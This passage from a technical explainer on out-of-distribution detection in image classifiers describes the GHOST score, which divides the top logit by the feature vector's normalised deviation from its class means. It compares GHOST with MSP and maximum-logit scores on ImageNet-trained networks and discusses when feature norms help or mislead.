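A detector can also keep the length and check whether it is normal for the predicted class. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *GHOST*, record the mean μ and standard deviation σ of every feature for each class, using only the training images that the network classifies correctly. For a new image with top class k, they add up the deviations from that class's means and divide the top logit by the sum:

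s = Σ_d |h_d − μ_{k,d}| / σ_{k,d}

GHOST = logit_k / s

Suppose a class has means of (4, 2), standard deviations of (1, 0.5) and weights of (1, 1).

| Feature vector | Norm | Logit | s | GHOST score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 2) | 5.4 | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| (2, 1) | 2.2 | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |
| (8, 4) | 8.9 | 12 | 8 | 1.5 |
| (80, 40) | 89.4 | 120 | 152 | 0.79 |

The last three vectors point in the same direction as the class mean but have the wrong length. The maximum logit would rank the longest one as the most familiar by far. GHOST gives the longest vector almost the same low score as the shortest, because s grows with the logit. Scaling up an input therefore cannot raise the score without limit.

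The team tested GHOST on two large networks trained only on ImageNet. The table gives AUROC for one of them, MAE-H, a vision transformer that first learned to fill in missing parts of images.

| Unfamiliar images | MSP | Maximum logit | GHOST |
|---|---|---|---|
| New classes, easy | 80% | 75% | 84% |
| New classes, hard | 75% | 71% | 81% |
| NINCO | 83% | 79% | 91% |
| OpenImage-O | 87% | 82% | 95% |

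The maximum logit did worse than MSP on all four datasets, which reverses the usual result from smaller networks. The other network, ConvNeXtV2-H, showed the same order with smaller differences. Long feature vectors for unfamiliar images could explain this, since the maximum logit depends more directly on length than MSP does. This evidence is indirect, because other properties of the logits could have the same effect.

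GHOST also treats classes more evenly. With any score that rises with the norm, a single threshold rejects more images from classes with short vectors. Rabinowitz and colleagues found that, at a threshold that accepted 10% of NINCO images, the standard deviation of the correct classification rate across classes was 21% of the average with GHOST, 45% with MSP and 50% with the maximum logit.

GHOST depends on each feature having a roughly bell-shaped distribution within a class. Statistical tests rejected this for about 3% of the distributions in the two large networks and 8% in DenseNet-121, where GHOST performed poorly. DenseNet-121 was also less accurate than the other networks, so the shape of its distributions may not be the only cause. On Places365, a dataset of scenes, GHOST was hardly better than MSP in MAE-H (83.0% against 82.3%) and slightly worse in ConvNeXtV2-H (82.7% against 83.2%).

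### Using the norm or removing it

The case for using the norm is strongest when the network was trained with normalised features or logits, although most of the evidence comes from small images.

Results for ordinary small classifiers vary too much to support a general rule. The plain L1 norm was a good detector in one CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, but GradNorm was close to chance in another. In these networks and in standard ImageNet ResNets, adding a norm term with a small adjustable weight is safer than multiplying the rest of the score by the norm. Clipping the largest activations can also help, but it needs testing on each network because ReAct, which uses this method, failed almost completely in a newer ResNet-50.

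Unfamiliar photographs can have larger feature norms than familiar ones in large pre-trained transformers and modern convolutional networks such as ConvNeXt. Normalising the features is the better default for these models, and it improved the Mahalanobis method in nearly all of them. The main exception is networks with uniform norms, such as the augreg transformers. An engineer can identify these without unfamiliar images by checking how much the norms of the training images vary within and between classes.

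Face recognition systems don't have to choose, because they can use the norm to judge image quality and still match faces by cosine.

Testing on random noise can be misleading. Liu and Qin used noise to set the weight of their norm term, and Sun and colleagues used it to choose ReAct's cutoff. In most of the networks that Müller and Hein examined, noise had short feature vectors, while natural unfamiliar photographs often had long ones. Noise would therefore make the norm look like a good detector in networks where it fails on real photographs. Photographs of objects from outside the training classes, such as those in NINCO, give a more realistic test.
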